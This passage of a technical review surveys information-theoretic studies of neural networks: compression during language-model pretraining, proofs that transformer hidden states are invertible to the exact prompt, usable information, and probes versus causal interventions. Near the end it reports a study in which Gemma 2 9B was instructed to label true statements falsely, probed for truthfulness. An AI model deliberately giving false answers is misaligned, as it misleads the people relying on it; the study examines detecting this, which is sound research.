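Longer labels gave ratios closer to 1, which Conklin and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining pushes models to represent tokens in context. Rare labels could produce the same result. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred exactly once, knowing either X or Y would identify a single activation. The two conditional entropies would then be equal, and optimality would be exactly 1 whatever the model had learned. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their quadgram estimates are noisy. They report that estimates for shorter labels begin to converge by 5,000 samples, so the problem is probably smaller for those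 labels.

### Two phases, in some models

The main experiment used 10,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from C4, a broad crawl of web text. The models came from the OLMo 2 family, whose developer, AI2, publishes checkpoints (copies saved during training).

In the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, complexity and expressivity first rose together. As the training loss began to flatten, complexity started to fall while expressivity stayed roughly level, so the path on the information plane looks like a 7. The 32B model also expanded and then compressed. With trigram and quadgram labels, expressivity fell along with complexity in the second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this is because the text before a given point is so similar to the text after it that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

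The 1B model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from a ratio of 1. In an interview with the two lead researchers, Bhatia (2026), in *Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting*, attributes this to training on 4 trillion tokens, far more than a model of that size can meaningfully hold. The article also presents the result as a theoretical account of why performance drops below about 7 billion parameters. Three sizes are too few to locate a threshold, though, and Conklin and colleagues' results for other model families do not follow the order of size:

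| Model | Training tokens per parameter (approximate) | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia 1.4B | 210 | Compressed |
| OLMo 2 7B | 570 | Compressed |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4,000 | Oscillated, moved away from a ratio of 1 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 6,500 | Some compression, but did not come close to a ratio of 1 |

These models sort better by tokens per parameter than by size. That fits Conklin and colleagues' suggestion that a model's capacity has to match its data, but five training runs sorted after the fact are weak evidence.

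In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found the phases in a wider range of models. They measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread their variance. If pᵢ is the share of variance along the i-th principal direction, effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). In both OLMo 2 and Pythia models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, effective rank collapsed briefly, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank. Effective rank describes the overall spread of activations without reference to any token, so the two groups use "compression" for different things. Whether a small model compresses may therefore depend on the measure.

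Li and colleagues also reproduced the sequence in a simple linear model. The final contraction occurred only when two conditions were both met: some tokens were much more common than others, and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were tokens. Nearly all language models meet both conditions, so a contraction late in training is not in itself evidence that a model has acquired a particular ability.

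### Which models score higher

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 finished models from six families. They correlated each measure with the models' average score on six benchmarks covering subjects such as competition mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following. These are rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity (token level) | −0.38 |
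| Expressivity (token level) | 0.08 |
| Optimality (token level) | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the estimated mutual information between a model's activations and the label "preferred" or "rejected". The labels come from the Tülu dataset, in which each prompt has two answers and raters preferred one of them. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred answers are often the more correct or relevant ones, which may explain why the measure predicts scores in mathematics and science. If so, the measure partly reflects how differently a model represents good and bad answers, which is already close to what the benchmarks test.

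The results for separate benchmarks are more informative than the average. Optimality predicted scores in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in instruction following, where the correlation was 0.07. Preference information had a correlation of 0.39 with instruction following. Llama models held more preference information after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. Among Gemma models, only the latest generation showed a consistent increase.

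These correlations do not show that compression causes ability, since better training data could raise both optimality and benchmark scores. Conklin and colleagues also computed correlations that control for parameter count, but the models differ in many other ways, including their data and post-training. Models in the same family also share many of these features, so the 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent ones would.

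The thesis also makes a better-controlled comparison, between 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights. BERT is an older language model that fills in masked words. Conklin measured each version after pretraining and compared the results with its scores after further training on two tasks. Overall entropy did not significantly predict either score. Versions that devoted a larger share of their information to single tokens tended to do better at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative (a correlation of 0.25). Versions that devoted a larger share to context tended to do better on a task that requires comparing two sentences (0.41). These results are still correlations, and the thesis did not test the optimality ratio here.

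Conklin and colleagues propose stopping pretraining when optimality no longer improves and using optimality to choose between checkpoints, but they leave both ideas for future work. Even if both succeed, optimality could be a good indicator of a model's abilities without causing them. To test causation, researchers would have to train models on the same data with and without added pressure to compress, then compare their abilities.

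### How optimal is "optimal"?

The abstract of *Learning is Forgetting* describes pretrained models as "optimally compressed" and approaching the information bottleneck bound. The bound on the plots is the straight line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z). According to a footnote, this line follows from the data processing inequality and is generally looser than the true frontier, the curve achieved by the best possible codes.

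Conklin and colleagues tried to compute the true frontier, but the calculation began to fail for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. In the largest case that worked, the curve levelled off at 0.7. Since no finished model had a token-level complexity above 0.15, they assumed all the models lie in a part of the plane where the frontier is straight.

That assumption is doubtful because the frontier is straight when the input completely determines the target, and a few tokens of text rarely determine the next ones. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y matches it 90% of the time, no code can carry more than 0.64 bits about Y for each bit it carries about X, so optimality cannot exceed 0.64. A full copy of X lies on the true frontier but scores only 0.53. A language model could fall below the line because it keeps useless information or because text is unpredictable, and the plot does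 not show which. Comparisons between models on the same text are safer, since the frontier is the same for all of them.

With back-off, the line is not a strict limit. The data processing inequality applies when Z depends on the text only through X, but Z depends on the whole preceding text and X covers at most four tokens. If the next word is a name from three sentences earlier, the activation may carry more information about that name than about the current token.

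A model can also have a high ratio without having learned much. In the box of four objects, a code that reports the colour on only half the draws has an optimality of 1, the same as a code that always reports it.

### What a fall in complexity means

I(X;Z) equals H(Z) minus the average H(Z|X=x), so it can fall either because all the activations crowd into fewer directions or because the activations for each token spread out. The second happens when a model mixes more context into each position. *Information Structure in Mappings* identifies this mixing as the main change during most of BERT's training. A fall in token-level complexity could therefore reflect more information about the surrounding text rather than forgetting. Conklin and colleagues' results partly support this reading, because in the better models a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger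 share was about the tokens just before it. However, complexity also fell with trigram and quadgram labels, so mixing in the nearest few tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Context from further back might still have the same effect.

The first step of the estimator discards the length of each vector. Suppose a layer's vectors point one way for red objects and the opposite way for blue ones, and have length 1 for squares and 3 for discs. Soft entropy would detect the colour but miss the shape. Conklin and colleagues reply that angle-only measures are standard in language research, and that vector lengths seem to encode mainly how frequent a word is.

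Averaging over layers could also hide opposite trends at different depths. Li and colleagues found their phases at intermediate layers as well as at the last one, which makes this somewhat less likely, though they used a different measure.

Several checks support the general shape of the curve. The 7B model still expanded and then compressed when Conklin and colleagues used 50 reference directions or took the text from two other datasets. Both phases also appeared when they weighted every label equally, regardless of frequency. But these checks all use the same estimator, so they can't show whether the activations lost information or only changed their arrangement.

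Two other studies from 2026 bear on that question, though neither examined these language models. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) found that entropy estimates level off and diverge strongly from the true values when the activations have too many dimensions for the available data, and concluded that many earlier information-plane analyses are unreliable. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) trained around 500 networks with built-in noise. Low information did not reliably go with tight clusters of same-class activations, and the relationship reversed under some training settings. One reason is that strong noise can destroy information without drawing the clusters together. Soft entropy is a smoothed form of binning that measures how directions are arranged, so a fall in the estimate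 is weak evidence that a model has lost information. The residual stream also tends to inhibit compression, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes, which is a further reason for caution.

### Whole models and single computations

Conklin and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that "complex distributed systems are not best understood in terms of their parts alone". Studies of single neurons or circuits may explain how a model performs one task without explaining what pretraining does to the whole model. Soft entropy requires only one pass through a sample of text, and it lets researchers compare models from different developers within an established theory. In Bhatia's interview, Hosking adds that behaviour does not necessarily reveal how a model represents information. A hundred candidate models could all get the same benchmark score, and developers could not tell which were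 better.

This is a reasonable case for looking inside models, but the evidence that optimality matters is that it correlates with benchmark scores. Nobody has yet shown that optimality can be used to identify the better of two models with equal scores.

The measure also does little to explain any single computation. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Knowing the model's optimality would not let anyone predict which layer supplies the answer, or how replacing one activation would change it. Optimality is averaged over every layer and up to 5 million token positions, and its calculation leaves out what later layers do with an activation. It does support the statistical prediction that, late in the 7B model's pretraining, the current token provides less information about the direction of a typical activation than it did at the peak of complexity. Many different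 mechanisms could produce that result.

During the contraction phase, variance becomes concentrated in a few leading directions, but these are not necessarily the directions the model relies on most. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10 directions from the OLMo 2 7B model's representations, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those 10, accuracy dropped to 15.5%. The second result is less informative, because keeping 10 directions out of thousands discards nearly everything.

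## How much of the input survives in hidden states and answer scores

A fall in soft entropy does not show whether a language model has lost information about its text or only rearranged it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that under fairly ordinary conditions a transformer loses no information about its prompt. The proof concerns the hidden state (another name for the activation vector) at the prompt's last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. The function from prompt to hidden state is injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same hidden state.

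### Why two prompts almost never share a vector

The theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each position can use only itself and the text before it. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient descent steps. Every component must also be real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness. The activation functions tanh and GELU meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a sharp corner.

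Take two prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last hidden state for weights θ. The proof studies the squared distance

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

1. Since h is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
2. At least one choice of weights separates the prompts. For example, an attention head can copy the first token that differs to the last position. So h is not zero for all weights.
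3. Random starting weights therefore produce a collision with probability zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so this holds for all of them at once.
4. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any. The trained weights therefore also avoid collisions with probability one.

An engineer could still build a collision by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

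The proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, which no computer stores. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) says the guarantee also excludes common practices such as gradient clipping and low-precision training. Much of the evidence for real models therefore comes from experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, counting a distance below 0.000001 as a collision. They found none in any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

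von Strauss found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models either, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. The distances between prompts grew with depth, but so did the length of the vectors, and after rescaling the distances stayed roughly stable.

### Getting the text back

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that finding it efficiently is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues propose an algorithm, SIPIT, that needs the hidden states at every position of one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on one candidate token after another until one produces a matching state. It then keeps that token fixed and tries candidates for the second position, and so on. Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes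 at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took about 3,900 seconds. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so success did not depend on predictable text.

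Someone with the model and a stored set of hidden states can use SIPIT to recover the user's exact words, which matters for privacy. This recovery is weaker evidence about compression than it seems, because each vector only has to identify one token out of about 50,000 once the earlier ones are known, which takes at most 15.6 bits. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. SIPIT is also a far more powerful decoder than any probe, because it runs a copy of the model at every step.

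Inversion also depends on restricting the search to real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that the components of a transformer can map different vectors to the same output, so a search over arbitrary input vectors may return something quite unlike the original.

### A measure that is always at its maximum

If every prompt has its own vector, then H(X|T) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(X). With exact arithmetic, this holds in every layer where the last position has drawn on the whole prompt, at every stage of training and even with random weights. Even a perfect measurement of I(X;T) would therefore not distinguish an early layer from a late one among these, or a capable model from an untrained one. The tanh networks of 2017 had the same problem, with I(X;T) at 12 bits in every layer. If the theorem applies to the models that Conklin and colleagues studied,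 the fall in complexity late in pretraining rearranged the activations without losing information about the text.

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives probing "a sound foundation", because a probe cannot fail for lack of information. This is true at least for properties that the text determines. But the hidden states of an untrained model also contain any such property, so finding it with a probe cannot show what the model has learned. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) make a similar point about image networks in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. They write that when an encoder never merges inputs, the remaining uncertainty is zero and "carries no information about the encoder".

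### Usable information

Shannon's definition of mutual information assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but are nearly useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

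Their alternative, V-information, starts from a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes a representation Z, or no input at all (∅), and returns a probability distribution over the target Y. The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

H_V(Y|Z) = inf E[−log₂ f[Z](Y)], over all f in V,

and the usable information is the improvement over predicting with no input:

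I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z).

Every family V must include predictors that ignore Z, so I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. When V is limited to linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, I_V is the variance the regression explains, up to scale. R² is therefore proportional to the information a linear decoder can use.

Unlike mutual information, V-information can differ depending on which variable is predicted from the other. Y may be easy to compute from Z while Z is practically impossible to compute from Y, as with the one-way functions that cryptography depends on. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. If the family of predictors is not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, even in high dimensions.

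### A scramble that keeps every bit

Suppose a layer encodes each object in the box as two numbers. The first, c, is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second, s, is +1 for a square and −1 for a disc. The next layer replaces c with the product cs and leaves s as it is.

| Object | First layer (c, s) | Second layer (cs, s) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
| Red disc | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
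| Blue square | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) |
| Blue disc | (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) |

No two objects share a pair of numbers in either layer, so both layers hold 2 bits about the object and 1 bit about its colour.

Now let V be logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers and converts it to a probability. In the first layer it can put a large weight on c and predict the colour with as much certainty as one likes, so the usable information is 1 bit. In the second layer, the red objects lie at two opposite corners of a square and the blue objects at the other two. Neither number correlates with colour, and the best logistic regression gives both of them zero weight and answers "50% red" every time. The usable information is 0 bits. (A straight line can still put three of the four objects on the correct side, but the penalty for the fourth cancels any gain in bits.)

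A decoder that can multiply its inputs can recover the colour, since cs times s is c. If a third layer did this multiplication, the usable information for logistic regression would return to 1 bit, while the mutual information would stay at 1 bit throughout. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because processing only makes existing information more usable, as *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it. Random layers had the same effect in Alain and Bengio's experiment, where they made handwritten digits easier to classify.

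A network's later layers also act as a decoder, but they can compute different things from a linear probe. They could do the multiplication, so the network may be able to use the colour even if logistic regression scores 0 bits.

### Recovering what a layer has just received

Spiridonov and colleagues measured usable information in nine image classifiers. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the layer's output and computed R² on new images. The score measures only how much of its own input a layer preserves in a form the decoder can use, not how much of the original photograph remains.

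In seven of the networks, R² was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 in the last, excluding layers whose filters cover a single pixel. A ratio that Spiridonov and colleagues call effective compression predicted R² more consistently than depth did. It is the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. This ratio explained irregularities that depth did not. For example, four layers of one network had identical dimensions but R² values of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and their ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6.

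Training made little difference to R². When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's trained weights with random ones, R² rose on average in 10 of 13 networks (the nine and four more trained on smaller images), but the average difference was never much above 0.1. Most of a layer's score therefore comes from its shape and the data it receives, so it makes sense to compare any such score with a random baseline.

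R² can also rank layers differently from mutual information. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the patches as Gaussian and added noise, which let them compute both measures exactly. In two layers, the trained filters transmitted fewer bits than random filters, yet at low noise a linear decoder recovered more of the patches' variance from the trained filters. Mutual information counts every direction that the noise leaves distinguishable, while R² gives more weight to directions with high variance. In layers that compress, the R² values are lower bounds on the variance that can be recovered, because wider nonlinear decoders recovered more.

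### Structure and noise for a limited observer

V-information needs a target. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask instead how much a limited observer can learn from a whole dataset X. They consider all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which measures learnable structure. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part of the data that stays random for this observer.

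A pseudorandom generator shows how time-bounded entropy differs from Shannon entropy. It stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no fast program can tell from true randomness. The string's Shannon entropy is k bits, but its time-bounded entropy for a fast observer is close to n. Its epiplexity is nearly constant because there is almost nothing to learn.

In practice, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and estimate epiplexity from the area under the loss curve above its final level. This crude estimate is usually several times larger than the one from their more rigorous method, but the two correlate well. They tested it on cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells, by training language models to predict the row after 48 updates. Under one rule, the loss dropped almost at once, so there was little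 structure and little randomness. Under another, the loss never improved, so the outcome was all noise to the model. Under a third, it kept falling slowly, which indicates high epiplexity. The starting row fully determines the outcome under all three rules, so the Shannon entropy of the outcome given the starting row is always zero.

Epiplexity describes a dataset and an observer, and shows that the amount of structure in the same data depends on the observer. It does not locate anything within a network.

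### Reading predictions before the last layer

The last step of a language model, the unembedding, multiplies the final vector by a matrix to produce a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The logit lens (2020) applies the same step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens often fails, partly because layers represent the same features differently. In more than half the layers of two of the models they tested, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

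Their tuned lens adds a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

Training fits the matrix A and the vector b so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities rather than the true next token. This makes the lens less likely to pick up information about the text that the model doesn't use in its prediction. Applying the lens at every layer gives a trajectory of predictions.

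The tuned lens also measures usable information, in this case what a decoder can extract with one linear correction (plus a constant) and the model's own unembedding. Its predictions generally improve with depth, so more information about the next token becomes usable. Some of that information was already present in a different format, and some is new information that attention brought in from other positions. The improvement alone doesn't show how much comes from each. When Belrose and colleagues took the directions that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model's hidden states, the model's output tended to change disproportionately, which suggests that the lens relies on features the model uses.

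### Yes-or-no questions about pictures

In *What do your logits know?*, Masha Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple studied how much information about an image a model retains when it only has to output one word. They gave three vision-language models (language models that also accept images) a picture and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" Some pictures came from CLEVR, which contains computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, and others from MSCOCO, which contains everyday photographs. They also blurred the pictures or added noise, which tended to flip the answer from yes to no. Then they trained probes, mostly linear, to predict details of the picture from the activations and scores that produced the first word of the answer.

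The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR. L is the number of layers, between 33 and 41 in these models. The target is the object in the question. The figures for colour and size are accuracies averaged over the classes. The figures for noise and the number of other objects are errors, so lower is better.

| What the probe receives | Target colour | Target size | Noise level (error) | Number of other objects (error) |
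|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens trajectory of two tokens | 62% | 81% | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 scores | 14% | 56% | 0.78 | 1.78 |
| Scores of all "yes" and "no" variants | 36% | 65% | 0.10 | 1.67 |
| Top 2L scores | 85% | 81% | 0.05 | 1.27 |
| Top 15L scores | 85% | 87% | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Top 15L scores, with only 20 visible per answer | 48% | 67% | 0.08 | 1.55 |
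| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A linear probe can recover very little from the two top scores. When probes predicted the noise level from them, the error was 0.77 or 0.78 in all three models, against a baseline of 1.00. Probes identified the type of noise 37% to 51% of the time, against 33% by chance. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that the noise is predictable from the scores with high accuracy, but these results are much weaker than that. The results only limit what a linear probe can recover, since two real numbers with enough digits could identify the entire input.

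A probe given 2L scores recovered the target's colour as accurately as one given the residual stream. This is probably because every score is a weighted sum of the entries of the same final vector, after rescaling. Each additional score is another measurement of that vector, and a few hundred scores contain much of its information.

Some of the colour information may come from the question instead of the picture, since the question often mentions the colour. (It always mentions the shape, which is why shape is not in the table.) Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the attributes that the question named from those it did not. Probes did better on the named attributes, but from only about L/2 scores they also recovered the unnamed ones with high accuracy, such as the size and material of a sphere that the question described only as blue.

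A two-token trajectory contains 2L numbers, so it can be fairly compared with the top 2L final scores. In all three models, linear probes recovered the target's colour better from the final scores than from the trajectory. For the number of other objects, the trajectory was better in Qwen, slightly worse in one of the other models and clearly worse in the other. Intermediate layers therefore offered no consistent advantage over final scores, which an outsider might be able to see.

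Results for the photographs were similar. One test measured whether a probe could tell if a photograph contained a person when the question was about something else. In Qwen, accuracy was 94% from the residual stream, 50% (chance) from the top two scores, 73% from 2L scores and 92% from 13L. From the two-token trajectory, a linear probe reached 75% and a small convolutional network reached 90%, a difference due only to the decoder because both used the same numbers. But with a longer trajectory that covered all the "yes" and "no" variants, the convolutional network did worse than the linear probe, 83% against 91%. When data are limited, a more flexible decoder can fail to recover information that is available to it.

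Many commercial services reveal only the top 20 scores. Probes limited to those scores were less accurate, but they still identified the target's colour from Qwen's scores 48% of the time, four times the chance rate. On two of the CLEVR tasks, probes beat chance after training on as few as 100 questions, and their accuracy levelled off at about 5,000.

### What should a general-purpose model discard?

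If the target Y is the answer to the yes-or-no question, the best code needs at most 1 bit, so nearly everything the probes recovered is surplus. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has to support follow-up questions, captions and other tasks that nobody specified in advance. They leave open what Y is for such a model.

The choice of Y matters because the 1999 objective can't be computed without it. In the box of four objects, the extra bit in a full copy is wasted only if no later question will be about shape. Likewise, a model that keeps the material of an unmentioned cube may compress poorly for the current question but still serve the rest of the conversation well. Conklin and colleagues used the next few tokens as Y, which matches the training objective reasonably well but doesn't cover everything a user might ask later.

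The possibility of follow-up questions explains why the residual stream keeps so much detail, since attention lets later positions draw on it. It explains the detail in the final scores less well, because later positions in a standard transformer read what enters each layer, while the last layer's output goes only to the unembedding and affects only the next token. A likelier explanation is that training does little to remove the detail. Each layer adds to the stream, so earlier content remains unless a later layer cancels it. The training loss depends on probabilities, and a token with almost no chance of being next contributes almost nothing to it. Its score can therefore vary with the material of a sphere while barely changing the loss.

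## Information that can be read from a network but is not used by it

A vision-language model answering a yes-or-no question still encodes the material of a sphere that the question doesn't mention, but it may never use that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applies both probes and interventions to a network on a task simple enough to compare their results layer by layer.

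### A transformer that counts

The network is a vision transformer with 12 layers. It cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token with its own vector of 768 numbers. An extra token, called CLS, corresponds to no patch. In the standard design, the network computes its answer from the final CLS vector alone.

Huang and Chang trained the network to count 1 to 10 black objects on an empty background. The objects were squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three. Each count had 100 images, a quarter of them reserved for testing, and the trained network counted the objects correctly in every image.

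At each layer, Huang and Chang used linear probes to predict the total count from a single token's vector. For the interventions, they used pairs of images, such as one with a square and a rectangle and another with only the square. They patched activations from one run into the other and checked whether the answer switched between 1 and 2.

| Token | Where a probe reads the count with over 90% accuracy | Where patching switches the answer |
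|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, present in one image only | Final layers | Early layers |
| Square, present in both images | Final layers | Middle layers |
| CLS | Middle and final layers | Final layers |

The rectangle's result in the early layers is unsurprising, since copying its activations there is much like drawing the rectangle into the other image. The square's result is more interesting because the square looks the same in both images. When Huang and Chang copied its middle-layer vector from the two-object run into the one-object run, the network answered 2, and the reverse copy made it answer 1. Yet probes could decode the count only poorly from object tokens in those layers. They decoded it well in the final layers, where copying the square's vector no longer had any effect.

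### Why the two measurements disagree

The result for the final layers partly follows from the network's design. An object token can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer copies information from it into CLS, so it cannot affect the answer after the last attention step. Huang and Chang suggest that attention stops passing the count to CLS near the end of the network. The object tokens probably contain the count because attention also copies information into them, and training does not penalise a copy that is never used.

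The CLS token in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still adding information from the object tokens to CLS, which would outweigh what they patched in. The network might ignore the count already in CLS, or it might combine that count with evidence from the object tokens. Patching CLS while blocking later attention to the object tokens would help distinguish these possibilities.

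The probe may have been too weak for the square in the middle layers. A linear probe with 768 inputs can fit 750 training images perfectly without finding a rule that works on new ones, and it would also miss a count encoded nonlinearly.

A token can also affect the answer while containing no information about it. In the scrambled code for the box of four objects, the colour c and the shape s are each written as +1 or −1. Suppose one token holds the product cs, another holds s, and a later layer multiplies them to get the colour. Each token alone has 0 bits of mutual information with colour, so even an unlimited decoder could not recover the colour from either one. But reversing the sign of either one always switches the answer between red and blue.

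Tests with more objects suggest that the middle-layer tokens hold a rough or partial count. One image contained a rectangle and two squares, and its partner contained only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vectors from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 at the eighth and ninth layers, but did not raise it to 3 at any layer. With a four-object image, copying the rectangle and one square briefly raised the answer to 3, but adding another square never raised it to 4. Huang and Chang found the same general patterns in 20 pairs of images. They tested only one trained network, and they call their account of attention preliminary.

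### Earlier evidence of unused information

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and held a property constant in the training data so that it could not help with the task. When every training sentence was in the past tense, a probe on one network still identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. For a network trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%.

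Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. In a related experiment, starting the same type of network with random word vectors reduced probe accuracy for tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. This is still above chance, so during their own training networks can also pick up properties they do not need.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by removing a property from BERT's activations. They trained a linear probe with direction w and removed that direction from each activation h:

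h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

They repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words from the edited activations. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
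|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Removing phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could read them well (the baseline accuracy, from always guessing the more common label, is 59.3%). Removing the part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. The last row shows little about grammatical relations specifically, because removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly all the information. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but they compared only six properties.

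They also wrote that a model cannot use a property if a probe for it does no better than chance. The scrambled colour code is a counterexample. Their procedure also removes only information that a linear probe can find.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating an internal state. Linear probes could read many task variables, but removing the probes' directions had either a weak effect or about the same effect as random controls.

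### Splitting a truth probe into parts

A probe's direction can influence the output even if the components most closely aligned with it have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma 2 9B to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly, and studied a probe for whether the statements were true. The probe, a single direction w in the residual stream, separated true from false statements almost perfectly.

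With a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 items, in which item i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the probe's reading of an activation h is approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the items twice, once by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and once by how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the model's output toward "True" or "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 items, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

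Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted the contributions of chosen items and counted how often the answer switched. Removing 16 shared items, which ranked high on both lists, switched 13% of answers, and removing 54 switched 27%. Removing equally large sets of probe-only items, which ranked high for the probe but not for the model, switched 6%, and removing random sets switched 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken it. When they chose the items on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only items was smaller: 12.2% of answers switched for shared items, 8.5% for probe-only items and 1.0% for random ones.

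In another comparison, every set had 16 items:

| Items removed | Answers switched | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive for the model's output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

These results do not fully support the title. Removing the probe's whole direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something that the model uses. Alignment alone was a poor guide because it does not account for how active an item is. Researchers could use the probe and the activations, without the model's output, to find 16 items with almost the full effect.

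In a test on 800 statements, the edit switched 90 of the model's answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The edit made the model answer "False" more often without making it honest, so the switches do not show that the items control deception. The main results also come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### Wrong answers and the scores behind them

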